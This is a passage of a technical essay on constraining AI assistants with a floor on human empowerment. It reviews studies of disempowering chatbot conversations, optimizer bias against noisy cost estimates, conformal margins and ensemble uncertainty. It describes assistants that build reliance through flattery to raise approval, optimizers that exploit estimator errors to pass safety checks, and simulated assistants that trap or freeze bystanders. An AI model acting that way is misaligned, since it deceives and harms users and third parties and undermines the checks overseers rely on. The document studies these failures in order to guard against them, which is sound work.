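For a real assistant, this depends on whether the behaviour that people reward also reduces their empowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related conflict in conversations with the chatbot Claude. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. AI classifiers rated 1.5 million conversations for their potential to disempower people in these ways. In a typical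 case, someone asks for the exact wording of a message to a partner and appears to send it unchanged.

The team then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of effect. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's value judgments or scripts, often with regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs continued to approve. An assistant trained to earn immediate approval would therefore have some incentive to disempower people, so a floor that ruled this out would be an active constraint.

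Developers do not usually train on raw ratings, however. They often train a preference model to predict which responses people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, using 360 artificial prompts selected to invite disempowering replies. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses; choosing from more responses means optimizing more strongly. This neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies substantially, whereas optimizing for raw approval would raise it.

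The conflict also seems concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. The overall rate of disempowerment potential was about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle but close to zero for software development. If a floor on empowerment followed the same pattern, it would affect the assistant's behavior in some personal conversations but not in most technical ones.

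That assumption is doubtful, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. Someone who sends the AI's message could still have written their own, so their empowerment in bits may not have changed. Their effective empowerment may have fallen, since a person who always presses "send" conveys almost no information by doing so. The study measured neither quantity. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and the people who give them may not be typical users.

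### How zero-mean noise becomes a biased cost

In the 100-plan example, the optimizer exploits existing errors in the estimates. Training with a Lagrange multiplier λ also optimizes the estimate directly. Whenever λ is above zero, each update adjusts the policy to lower the estimated cost, which for a floor is the estimated shortfall in empowerment.

Let Cᵢ be the true cost of action i and Cᵢ + εᵢ its estimate, where each error εᵢ averages zero. The lowest estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for any particular action j:

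minᵢ (Cᵢ + εᵢ) ≤ Cⱼ + εⱼ

Averaging over the errors removes εⱼ from the right-hand side. The inequality holds for every j, including the action with the lowest true cost, so

E[minᵢ (Cᵢ + εᵢ)] ≤ minᵢ Cᵢ

The lowest estimated shortfall is too low on average, or at best correct, even though each estimate is correct on average. For example, suppose two actions both have a true shortfall of 0.6 bits, and each estimate is independently 0.2 bits too high or too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.4 bits in three cases out of four and 0.8 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5 bits, 0.1 below the true value. With 100 actions that have the same true shortfall, and normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 bits, the lowest estimate is about 0.63 bits too low on average.

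*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) demonstrates this effect in reverse for rewards, where the optimizer maximizes and the bias is upward. Estimation errors of any kind can cause this upward bias, whether they come from a noisy environment or an imperfect neural network. In the paper's simulation with independent normal errors, the bias grows with the number of actions.

A policy update normally weighs cost against reward instead of minimizing cost alone, but the bias remains. Suppose the optimizer picks the action k with the highest value of Rᵢ − λ(Cᵢ + εᵢ), where Rᵢ is the reward. By the same argument as before, the apparent score of k is on average at least as high as the best true score, while the true score of k cannot be higher than that. The apparent score exceeds the true one by −λεₖ, so εₖ must be zero or negative on average. The optimizer therefore tends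 to choose actions whose cost it underestimates.

Many algorithms then spread this bias from one step to another. Instead of waiting for an episode to end, they bootstrap, which means that they use the estimate for the next step to update the estimate for the current one:

target for Q(s, a) = c + γ minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the estimated total future cost, c is the immediate cost, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The minimum on the right tends to be too low, which makes the estimate for the current step too low, and the error carries back to earlier steps. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same process for overestimated rewards. If an episode has ten decisions like the one above, each with two equally costly actions and fresh errors of ±0.2, each decision lowers the estimate by 0.1 bits on average. Without discounting, the estimate at the first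 decision is then 1 bit too low on average.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger show in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) that the bias and its accumulation also occur in actor-critic methods, where one network, the critic, estimates value and another, the actor, adjusts its behaviour to raise that estimate. The bias therefore doesn't require an explicit search through a list of actions.

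The multiplier λ depends on the same estimate, so an error in the estimate can move it in the wrong direction. That is how an overestimate of 0.5 bits brought the travel assistant's λ down to zero while the assistant was still violating its floor of 1.2 bits. If the assistant instead leaves the user 1.3 bits and the estimator returns 1.1, λ rises at every update, and the assistant gives up more and more helpfulness to correct a violation that does not exist.

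### Measured underestimation

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lag, an algorithm that learns from stored data and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit cost. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the algorithm's estimate. On two simulated control tasks, the estimate was far too low and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

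Stored data may be partly responsible, because they come from earlier policies and can mislead the estimator about the current one. But in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in CPO and PID Lagrangian, two algorithms that learn from the current policy's own data. Across several environments, the algorithms' cost estimates were consistently and significantly below the true costs, each approximated from 1,000 episodes.

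The two teams' proposed corrections are better evidence that underestimation causes violations than the fact that the two occur together. Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, uses an upper confidence bound on cost, and Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, adds a cost for states that resemble earlier unsafe ones. Both raised the cost estimates and reduced violations. When Wu and colleagues removed the confidence bound but kept the rest of CAL, violations increased significantly, and on two robot navigation tasks training never settled on a policy within the limit.

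Both teams had an easier estimation problem than the designer of an empowerment floor. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the simulator provided the cost of each step without noise, so the algorithm only had to estimate how future costs would add up. With empowerment, the value at each step is itself an estimate.

Noise in a constraint does not always lead to violations. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving a workspace. Random noise in its distances to these boundaries made it too cautious. When the distances were exact but the planner's model of motion had an 80% speed error, it violated the constraints in three of five runs.

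One possible reason is that a path has to pass the check at every step, so an unsafe path may need several lucky errors to get through, and one unlucky error can rule out a safe path. If each unsafe plan in the 100-plan example had to pass two checks with independent errors, its chance of passing would fall from 2.3% to 0.05%, and the selected risk would fall from 90% to 5%. Repeated checks give less protection with a learned estimator, because it is likely to make the same error in similar states. Several empowerment estimators also rely on a learned model of what actions lead to, and an error in such a model caused the violations here.

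### Coverage of random inputs and of returned decisions

A designer can allow for the estimator's errors by measuring them on held-out data and tightening the constraint by a margin. Conformal prediction does this with a statistical guarantee. The designer draws random inputs, records how far the learned constraint is too lenient at each one, and sets the margin large enough to cover about 90% of these errors. The margin then covers the error on a new random input from the same source with at least 90% probability.

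Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues note in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) that optimizers systematically exploit small errors in learned constraints, so they build such margins into optimization problems. Their guarantee also assumes that, among decisions that truly satisfy the constraint, and likewise among those that don't, passing the learned check is unrelated to whether the margin covers the error. That is hard to accept in a case like the 100-plan example, where an unsafe plan passes because its error is unusually large.

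Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that coverage of random inputs does not, by itself, limit the selected risk at all. Their proof uses a problem with two dimensions, which can stand for an assistant's plan. Let v be the share of a task that the assistant takes over and u how hard it makes its choices to undo, both between 0 and 1. A plan is truly acceptable if

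u + v ≤ 1

The learned constraint omits u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error is exactly u. If random plans are spread evenly over the square, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so a margin that covers 90% of the errors is about 0.9. Adding this margin tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1.

Now suppose that a higher v always makes the plan more helpful, so the optimizer sets v to 0.1. If a task favours a low u, the optimizer sets u to 0, and the total of 0.1 is acceptable. If a task favours a high u, it sets u to 1, and the total of 1.1 violates the constraint. The selected risk is therefore the share of tasks that favour a high u. This share can be anything from 0% to 100%, although the margin covers 90% of random plans in every case.

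A stricter margin makes the violation smaller but no less frequent. At 99% coverage the limit on v is about 0.01, and the tasks that favour a high u produce a total of 1.01. The problem also remains when the learned constraint is right on average. If the designer fills in the missing u with its average of 0.5, the errors average zero and the margin is about 0.4, but the limit on v is again 0.1.

Thind and colleagues then ran experiments on three engineering benchmarks. Like an empowerment floor, each benchmark sets a minimum, either for the benzene output of a methane reactor, the product flow of the Williams–Otto chemical plant, or the pressure at every junction of the Hanoi water network. The optimizer used a learned model of the constrained quantity, and a simulator checked the optimizer's decisions. Each benchmark had five runs, with 200 objectives in each run.

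| Benchmark | Violation rate without a margin | Violation rate with a conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 0.488 | 0.485 |
| Williams–Otto plant | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| Hanoi water network | 0.507 | 0.485 |

The margin covered 89% to 94% of random inputs, as intended, but it barely changed the violation rates. In 6 of the 15 runs, violations were slightly more frequent with the margin than without it. The margins had little effect partly because they were small. For the reactor and the plant, the team had already fitted the models to err on the safe side at most training points, so covering 90% of random inputs required little extra margin, and in two runs the margin was slightly negative. A larger margin might have prevented more violations, but the designer could not have told from the coverage figures that one was necessary.

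A separate experiment on the reactor and the plant measured coverage directly, using random objectives not designed to find weak spots. Over 30 runs, the margin covered between 89.5% and 99% of random inputs, but its coverage of returned decisions was below 90% in 26 runs and only 17% in the worst case. The team also checked random points as close to the constraint boundary as the returned decisions. In almost every run, the margin's coverage of these points was 12 to 70 percentage points higher than its coverage of the returned decisions. The poor coverage therefore came mainly from which points the optimizer chose near the boundary, rather than from a general weakness of the models there.

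To test whether the objective caused this choice, the team added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a fixed safe point. As they strengthened the penalty, coverage of the returned decisions rose, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This supports the earlier point that an optimizer exploits errors when the constraint is active and stops when its objective no longer pushes it to the boundary.

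Requiring 99% coverage of random inputs only partly solved the problem. On the reactor, it protected all the returned decisions when the learned model was a formula, but made the objective 20% to 26% worse than at 90% coverage. When the learned model was a neural network, coverage of the returned decisions still fell 3 to 23 percentage points short of the target.

### Why reweighting cannot repair the calibration data

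When calibration data differ from the cases that occur in use, a standard correction is to weight the examples. If a certain kind of case is three times as common in use as in the data, each example of it gets three times the weight. This works only if every kind of case that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the data.

An active constraint breaks this requirement. In the two-dimensional example, the optimizer always returns a plan with v at exactly its limit, about 0.1. A plan drawn at random from the square has zero probability of lying on that line, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Thind and colleagues prove the same for learned constraints in general, provided that the errors vary continuously and the designer uses the calibration data to adjust only the constraint's margin. Reweighting fails even if the constraint is active only some of the time, as in another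 of their experiments, where it was active at 64% of the returned decisions for the reactor and 70% for the plant.

An assistant that writes text chooses from a finite number of messages, so the proof does not strictly apply to it, but in practice the difficulty is much the same. If the optimizer returns a plan that random sampling produces once in a million draws, a calibration set of 10,000 random plans has a 99% chance of missing it. Thind and colleagues instead calibrate on the decisions that the optimizer returns.

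### When the constraint is empowerment and the optimizer is a policy

These experiments covered control tasks and engineering problems, and none involved empowerment. The mechanism requires only a noisy estimate, an active constraint and an optimizer, so there is good reason to expect it with an empowerment floor too, though it is harder to say how strong it would be.

The solvers in Thind and colleagues' study work on each problem separately, with a fixed learned constraint. A learned policy instead changes gradually over many updates, each of which moves it towards behaviour with a higher estimated score. It does not choose from a list of 100 plans, so a designer cannot read the selected risk from a table like the one above. A policy also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. If it finds a type of reply that the estimator overrates, the policy may use it in thousands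 of conversations, and the violations will not be independent.

The estimate may also be out of date. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares its method with four others that learn from stored records of states, actions and later states. Three of the four estimate how much information the actions carried under the policy that produced the records. The paper is about an agent's own empowerment, but a person's empowerment also depends on the assistant's policy. In the lamp example, suppose an estimator has learned only from an assistant that left the wiring alone, and does not take the assistant's policy as an input. It still returns 1 bit after training has led the assistant to toss coins and the person has lost all control.

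Some empowerment estimates, such as the single-token score in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, are much noisier than the ones in the 100-plan example. For the person who makes the usual choice 97% of the time, the score is 0.04 bits for that choice and 6.6 bits for any of the three rare ones. If an optimizer scored 100 plans with one observation each, there would be a 95% chance that at least one plan scored 6.6 bits, even if the person's entropy were 0.24 bits under every plan. The paper does not use the score to select plans this way.

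Finally, the bias is harder to measure for empowerment than for an ordinary cost. Wu and colleagues could approximate a policy's true cost by averaging over 100 episodes, because the simulator gave the cost at every step. No simulator or log contains a person's empowerment. Running an assistant for more episodes provides more samples of what people did and what followed, but the designer still needs an estimator to turn those samples into an empowerment value in bits.

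## Errors particular to human empowerment

The errors in the 100-plan example were random, so better measurements of each plan would have reduced them. But some errors in estimates of a person's empowerment persist however much data the designer collects. The estimator may treat a record of the person's choice as an effect of that choice, count options that do not exist, describe the person as they were before using the assistant, or leave out everyone except the user.

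### Actions that are easier to decode

An assistant can raise a variational bound on empowerment by making the person's actions easier for the decoder to predict. Suppose a person presses four working buttons equally often, and each button makes a slightly different change to a cluttered page. If the decoder assigns a probability of 0.4 to the button pressed, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.68 bits. If the assistant then tidies the page so that the changes stand out, and the probability rises to 0.95, the bound rises to 1.93 bits. The person's empowerment was 2 bits throughout, so the new bound is tighter and still valid.

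The bound stays valid even if the assistant also removes control. Suppose the assistant tidies the page but rewires the buttons in pairs, so that they lead to only two results. True empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. Because both buttons in a pair now lead to the same result, the decoder can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, which makes the bound 1 bit. The estimate has risen from 0.68 bits to 1 while the person's control has halved, but it does not exceed the control that remains.

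This protection requires the designer to score the decoder on fresh presses made with the current assistant. Mohamed and Rezende use a separate network to output the estimate. That network lacks this protection and can be wrong about pages unlike those it was trained on. If a green tick followed every working button in the training data, the network may return about 2 bits for any page with green ticks. Optimizing the assistant against this estimate then favours ticks, whether or not the buttons work. More records from the earlier assistant would not correct the error, because none of them shows a tick after a dead button. Fresh presses with the new assistant would reveal it, because the decoder would score far below the network's estimate.

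A confirmation that names the person's choice causes a different problem. Say the person picks one of four hotels, and the assistant writes the choice in an activity log but always books the same hotel. If the log counts as part of the later state, the person has 2 bits of empowerment over that state, though none over the booking. More data would only confirm the 2 bits. To find the error, the designer has to recompute the estimate with the booking alone as the outcome. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) uses a similar construction in a proof. An agent's m-bit action sets only a variable unrelated to the one of interest, and the agent has m bits of empowerment over that unrelated variable.

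Such traces are harder to remove when they are part of the outcome itself. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020), which is about agents that learn their own skills, describes how an agent could signal its current skill by lifting its arm to 9 cm or 10 cm. The two movements are nearly the same, but a decoder can identify the skill from the height. The paper's remedy is to add noise to the decoder's input. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, two equally likely heights of 9 and 10 cm carry about 0.007 bits, while heights of 10 and 60 cm carry almost 1 bit. Independent noise cannot increase mutual information, so the bound remains valid. But the noise also hides small differences that people care about, such as one digit of an account number.

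Mutual information also does not measure how far apart the outcomes are. *CIC* (2022) gives the example of an agent with four skills in a grid of 100 cells. If each skill takes the agent to a different neighbouring cell, mutual information already reaches its maximum of 2 bits, although the agent never visits the other cells. Similarly, a test that gives a person four instructions returns 2 bits whether the instructions take them across a city or to the next room. Repeating the test does not reveal the difference, so the designer needs more varied instructions.

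Finally, the estimator may have information that the person lacks. Suppose the assistant shuffles what the four buttons do before every press and stores the new order in its memory. If the estimator's input includes that memory, its estimate is 2 bits, because the order and the button together determine the result. But the person can't see the order and has no control, because each result has a probability of one in four whichever button they press. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged but can reduce a decoder's success rate to zero. Asking the person to produce a particular result would expose the problem, since they would succeed only 25% of the time.

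### Options that do not exist

A reachable-option model can overstate empowerment when a planner chains its predictions. If the model predicts that a person can get from A to B and from B to C, the planner treats C as reachable from A, so one false link can add every state beyond it. Suppose a person can reach 16 states, and a locked door separates them from 1,000 others. If the model wrongly predicts that they can get through the door, the count rises to 1,016 and the estimate rises from 4 bits to about 10.

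The evidence for this comes from simulated agents navigating to goals, not from people. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) trained a goal-conditioned value function, a model that estimates how many steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. Their planner used these estimates to search for the shortest route through stored observations. They warned that if the model wrongly predicts that two distant states are close, the search will exploit this "wormhole" as if the agent could teleport. In one experiment they stored 1,000 observations for each house, or about a million ordered pairs, so even an error rate of one in 100,000 would leave around ten wormholes per house.

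The model also needs a way to represent "never". The true distance to an unreachable state is infinite, which an ordinary network cannot output, so Eysenbach and colleagues had theirs predict probabilities for each number of steps, with a last category for all longer distances. Without this design, their agent did worse than one that moved at random. (Combining several models also helped, raising success by 10–20% on distant goals.)

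Planning can correct some errors as well as exploit them. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) found that learned value functions had features that a correct value function could not have. Planning a few steps ahead with a learned model of the environment reduced the local errors, and combining values along a graph reduced the larger ones. An empowerment estimator that planned this way would still depend on the accuracy of the learned model and the graph.

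*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies planners that generate their own targets. Some targets were states that could never exist, and others were states the agent could no longer reach. In the test game, for example, an agent that has picked up a sword cannot drop it, so every state without the sword is out of reach. In one experiment, about 3% of generated targets were impossible and about 5% were temporarily unreachable. A person's options can expire in the same way, as when the deadline for cancelling a hotel booking passes. An option model trained on records from before the deadline may still count cancellation as an option afterwards.

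More data of the same kind does not solve this. A common training method takes its targets from later in the same episode, so the agent reached every target in the data. The model sees no examples of failure and may predict that unreachable targets are reachable too. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate evaluator on targets drawn 50% from the same episode, 25% from other episodes and 25% from the planner's own generator. Each update raises the predicted distance to an unreachable target. Planners that used this evaluator chose unreachable targets less often and did better on new tasks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this matters for planners that build whole sequences of subgoals, because invented subgoals can make a sequence look "too good to be true".

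Lucky outcomes in the data can create false options even when the data also contain failures. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in mazes with teleporters that send them to one of three exits at random. Some exits lead to areas from which the agent cannot reach its goal. In the stored data, the lucky trips made the teleporter look like a shortcut, and planners that took it succeeded only about 33% of the time. The paper's method examines where every exit could lead before it chooses a route. It succeeded 91.2% of the time on the teleporter mazes, compared with 44.3% when the usual learned distance replaced this step.

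The learning rule can make such an error permanent. Bae and colleagues learn values with a type of loss that can give better-than-expected outcomes more weight than worse-than-expected ones, which helps a learner find the best behaviour in mixed data. But the loss treats good luck the same as a good choice. Suppose better-than-expected outcomes get nine times the weight, and a customer-service line grants one refund request in three. The estimated chance of a refund then settles at 0.82, and more records don't lower it. A model that counts every option with at least an even chance of success would include the refund.

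In all these cases, the designer can find the error by having people try a sample of the options that the model attributes to them. The sample should include options that, according to the model, are available only because of the assistant's behaviour, since the optimizer is most likely to rely on false options of this kind.

### A person who changes with the assistant

Even an accurate model of what a person can do goes out of date if the assistant changes the person. For instance, if someone came to accept most of the assistant's suggestions, the fixed language model in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* would still predict what they would have written at the start.

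Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out what such a change can do when an assistant can only give advice. In each round, the person does what the advice directs with probability ε and what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. This reliance then changes from round to round:

new ε = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the assistant's message builds reliance, which is high for flattery and zero for a plain answer, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The assistant's reward is the person's approval. Oberman assumes that people who rely on the assistant second-guess it less and approve of it more, so a message that builds reliance lowers approval somewhat now but raises it by more later.

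In the paper's main example, such a message carries an immediate penalty of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Reliance does not fade, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. If the assistant sends the message in the first round of a 15-round session, the later gains total 0.097, less than the penalty. With 16 rounds they total 0.102, so building reliance becomes worthwhile. If the relationship has no end, the assistant does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, after which ε is about 0.47.

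In each round, the person in the example chooses between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Without the assistant, they would always choose the hard task, but the assistant always advises the easy one. At ε = 0.47 they still choose the hard task 53% of the time, so the average value they obtain per round falls from 1 to 0.53.

An estimate in bits can move in the opposite direction. At the start, the person's choice is completely predictable, so effective empowerment is zero. Once they follow the advice 47% of the time, their choice is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, and effective empowerment is nearly 1 bit. A floor of 0.5 bits would therefore reject the assistant before it had any influence and accept it afterwards. Empowerment itself stays at 1 bit if the estimator treats every choice as free, because the two tasks still lead to different outcomes. If the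 "action" is instead what the person intended before following or ignoring the advice, the most information that their intentions can carry into outcomes falls from 1 bit to 0.34.

Oberman rejects empowerment as a measure of loss, because a figure in bits does not show what people can still achieve by their own standards. The paper's disempowerment index uses value instead. It compares what the person could have attained without the assistant at the start with what they can expect now:

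index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

Displacement is the value already lost because earlier advice led to a worse situation. Channel loss is the gap between what the person could attain alone from the current situation and what they could guarantee if the assistant gave the worst possible advice. The credit is how much better the actual advice is than the worst. If the assistant in the example always recommended the hard task, then at ε = 0.47 the channel loss and the credit would both be 0.47 per round, and the index would be zero. The person would do well only while the advice stayed good, so a floor meant to protect control should limit the channel loss without subtracting the credit.

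Checking ε when the assistant is launched does not limit the eventual loss, because the conversation itself changes ε. A cap from outside, which keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation, does limit the channel loss. With a discount factor γ and a value of at most 1 per round, the loss is no more than

cap / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.9, the most anyone can attain in total is 10, and a 5% cap limits the channel loss to 5. For γ = 0.95, the most anyone can attain is 20, and the same cap limits the loss to 20, which is no protection. The cap therefore has to be stricter when a longer future matters to the person.

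The cap does not limit displacement. Suppose the assistant's advice can lead the person into a bad situation they can never leave, and the assistant pushes towards it every round. Under a 5% cap, the person has a 99.4% chance of being there after 100 rounds. The assistant also still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Resetting ε often enough, as in the 15-round sessions, removes that incentive but does not undo displacement. Neither safeguard restores skills that have faded from disuse. For example, someone who has followed turn-by-turn directions for a year may no longer know the route.

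The results are theoretical, and the paper does not measure how quickly real people come to rely on advice. It also treats people as either following advice or ignoring it, which leaves out anyone who uses advice to make a better plan of their own. The model shows how reliance could make an estimate misleading, but it can't show how often this happens.

Even very large logs of ordinary usage cannot distinguish ε = 0 from ε = 0.47 if the assistant recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The designer could instead ask people for their plans before showing them the advice, or randomly vary harmless advice, and count how often their behaviour changes. The designer would have to repeat the test as people keep using the assistant, because a result from the first week is weak evidence of reliance a year later.

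### People outside the constraint

An assistant can keep its user's empowerment above the required minimum and still take control away from someone else. Suppose four meeting rooms are free, and a manager's assistant reserves three of them so that the manager can decide later. The manager can still choose among at least three rooms, or 1.58 bits. A colleague who could previously choose among four rooms, or 2 bits, now has one room left, or 0 bits. More data about the manager would not fix this error, because even a perfect estimate of the manager's empowerment would leave out the colleague.

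Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated environments, to measure this effect. Each environment is a 5×5 grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes out of people's way or into it. The assistant trains only to help the user. The bystander's loss is

loss = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over the episode, with later steps counting slightly less. The reference assistant acts at random. The bystander counts as disempowered if the loss is positive.

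The team generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind in two ways, either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximize user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
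| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants. In sampled runs, assistants disempowered the bystander by standing on the bystander's goal, narrowing a passage, trapping the bystander, or freezing them whenever they moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats their movements as interference. The other assistant gains less from freezing the bystander because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

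The percentages count how often a loss occurred, not how large it was, and the grids are small and crowded with obstacles. They therefore don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. They also depend on what the trained assistant is compared with. In one layout the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box in place because the user's goal never appears there. An assistant that acts at random sometimes moves the box, so the trained one causes a loss compared with it, but not compared with having no assistant. A designer who wants to protect bystanders must therefore decide what bystanders should be able to expect.

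Measuring bystanders' empowerment would reveal losses that the floor on the user's empowerment misses, but it also requires an estimator. The one in Disempower-Grid simulates the next three steps with everyone else, including the assistant, moving at random. Suppose a bystander can stay in a room or leave it, but the assistant always shuts the door when they try to leave, so they have no control over where they end up. If the estimator assumes that the assistant shuts the door only one time in five, it returns 0.61 bits. More simulated runs would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the estimator has to use the assistant's actual behaviour.

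Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. A sum cannot guarantee anyone a minimum, because a total of 4 bits could mean 2 bits each or 4 bits for one person and none for the other. A separate floor for each person would guarantee a minimum, but the designer would need to know who is affected and what each person can do. Yang and colleagues warn that this may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

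## Subtracting a margin for uncertainty, with one estimator or several

Whoever a floor protects, its designer can guard against optimistic errors by lowering the estimate before comparing it with τ. Let m be the estimate for a plan, or the mean estimate if there are several estimators, and let σ be the standard deviation of its error. The assistant may use the plan only if

m − kσ ≥ τ

The left-hand side is the pessimistic estimate, also called a lower confidence bound. The designer chooses k, and the margin is kσ.

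### How large the margin has to be

In the 100-plan example, the floor is 3 bits, the unsafe plans are at 2.5 bits, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 bits. With k = 1 the margin is 0.25 bits, so an unsafe plan passes only if its estimate is at least 0.75 bits, or three standard deviations, too high. The probability of this is 0.135% per plan, so the chance that at least one of the 100 plans passes falls from 90% without the margin to 12.6% with it.

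| Margin | Selected risk, 100 unsafe plans | Selected risk, 10,000 unsafe plans | Chance that a safe plan at 3.5 bits passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | over 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 bits (k = 1) | 12.6% | over 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 bits (k = 2) | 0.3% | 27% | 50% |

A margin that is ample for 100 plans is therefore too small for 10,000, and every increase also rejects more safe plans.

The hardest unsafe plans to reject are those just below the floor, which pass whenever the error exceeds kσ. For normal errors the probability of this is at most e^(−k²/2), so the chance that at least one of N such plans passes is at most N e^(−k²/2). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ gives

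k = √(2 ln(N/δ))

The required k grows roughly as √(2 ln N) for large N. If the errors are independent and the acceptable risk is 5%, the exact values are 3.3 for 100 plans, 4.4 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. Searching a hundred times as many plans adds only about one standard deviation to the margin, but the margin is already large. At k = 4.4 it is 1.1 bits, and the safe plan at 3.5 bits passes less than 1% of the time.

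Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar bound for a language model that draws K responses and returns the one with the highest average score from a panel of learned judges. Apart from any constant offset, the average score overstates the quality of the returned response by at most √(2v ln(K/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, where v measures the spread of the average score's error. The errors of different responses don't have to be independent. But if the search reacts to earlier scores, as a policy does in training, the assumptions about the errors must hold given all earlier responses and scores. Once the policy has found a type of response that the estimator overrates, the error on the next such response no longer averages zero.

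The bound also assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The single-token score in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* breaks this assumption. For the person who makes the usual choice 97% of the time, the score has a mean of 0.24 bits and a standard deviation of 1.13 bits. The other 3% of the time, the score is 6.6 bits, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would produce a score that high less than once in 100 million draws.

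### Where the standard deviation comes from

The 100-plan example assumes that the designer knows σ. With a single estimator, the designer can measure its errors in small worlds where exact calculation is possible, but the errors may be larger elsewhere. Some models also output an uncertainty estimate for each input. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes two ways to do this in models that predict people's preferences. One approximates the range of model weights that are plausible given the data. The other trains the model to output a variance as well as a mean. This variance reflects noise in the data, so it may be small for a kind of plan that is absent from the training data.

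The most common approach for such preference models is an ensemble, a set of models trained with different random seeds and sometimes on differently resampled data. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and the spread measures the uncertainty. The predictions tend to be similar where there is enough data to determine the answer, and to differ where the models have to extrapolate. Ensembles also work for models that predict the results of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends planning more cautiously, looking fewer steps ahead or collecting more data where the predictions of such models differ. A designer could calculate empowerment under each model and use the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty.

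Song and colleagues' three training runs gave empowerment estimates of 0.472, 0.426 and 0.366 bits for the same agent. The average is 0.421, which would pass a floor of 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.053, so at k = 1 the pessimistic estimate is 0.368 and the agent fails. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and the standard deviation doesn't capture any error common to all three.

A designer can also take the lowest estimate in the ensemble instead of subtracting a multiple of the spread. With normal errors, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below, so adding members makes the rule stricter. A single faulty member can also block a plan. If four members return 3.5 bits and one returns 2.5, the mean is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Subtracting half a standard deviation (k = 0.5) gives 3.1,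 which passes a floor of 3 bits, but the lowest estimate fails it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined five models of human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and found that taking the lowest score worked less well than the alternatives, which included the mean minus one standard deviation. But they were judging the quality of responses. With a hard floor, a single low estimate might be the correct one, and ignoring it could cause a violation.

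Taking the more pessimistic of two estimates is also a weak remedy for the bias that optimization causes. On two robot navigation tasks, Gao and colleagues used the higher of two cost estimates, which reduced the underestimation of cost but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlated errors in the two networks.

### Applying the margin during training

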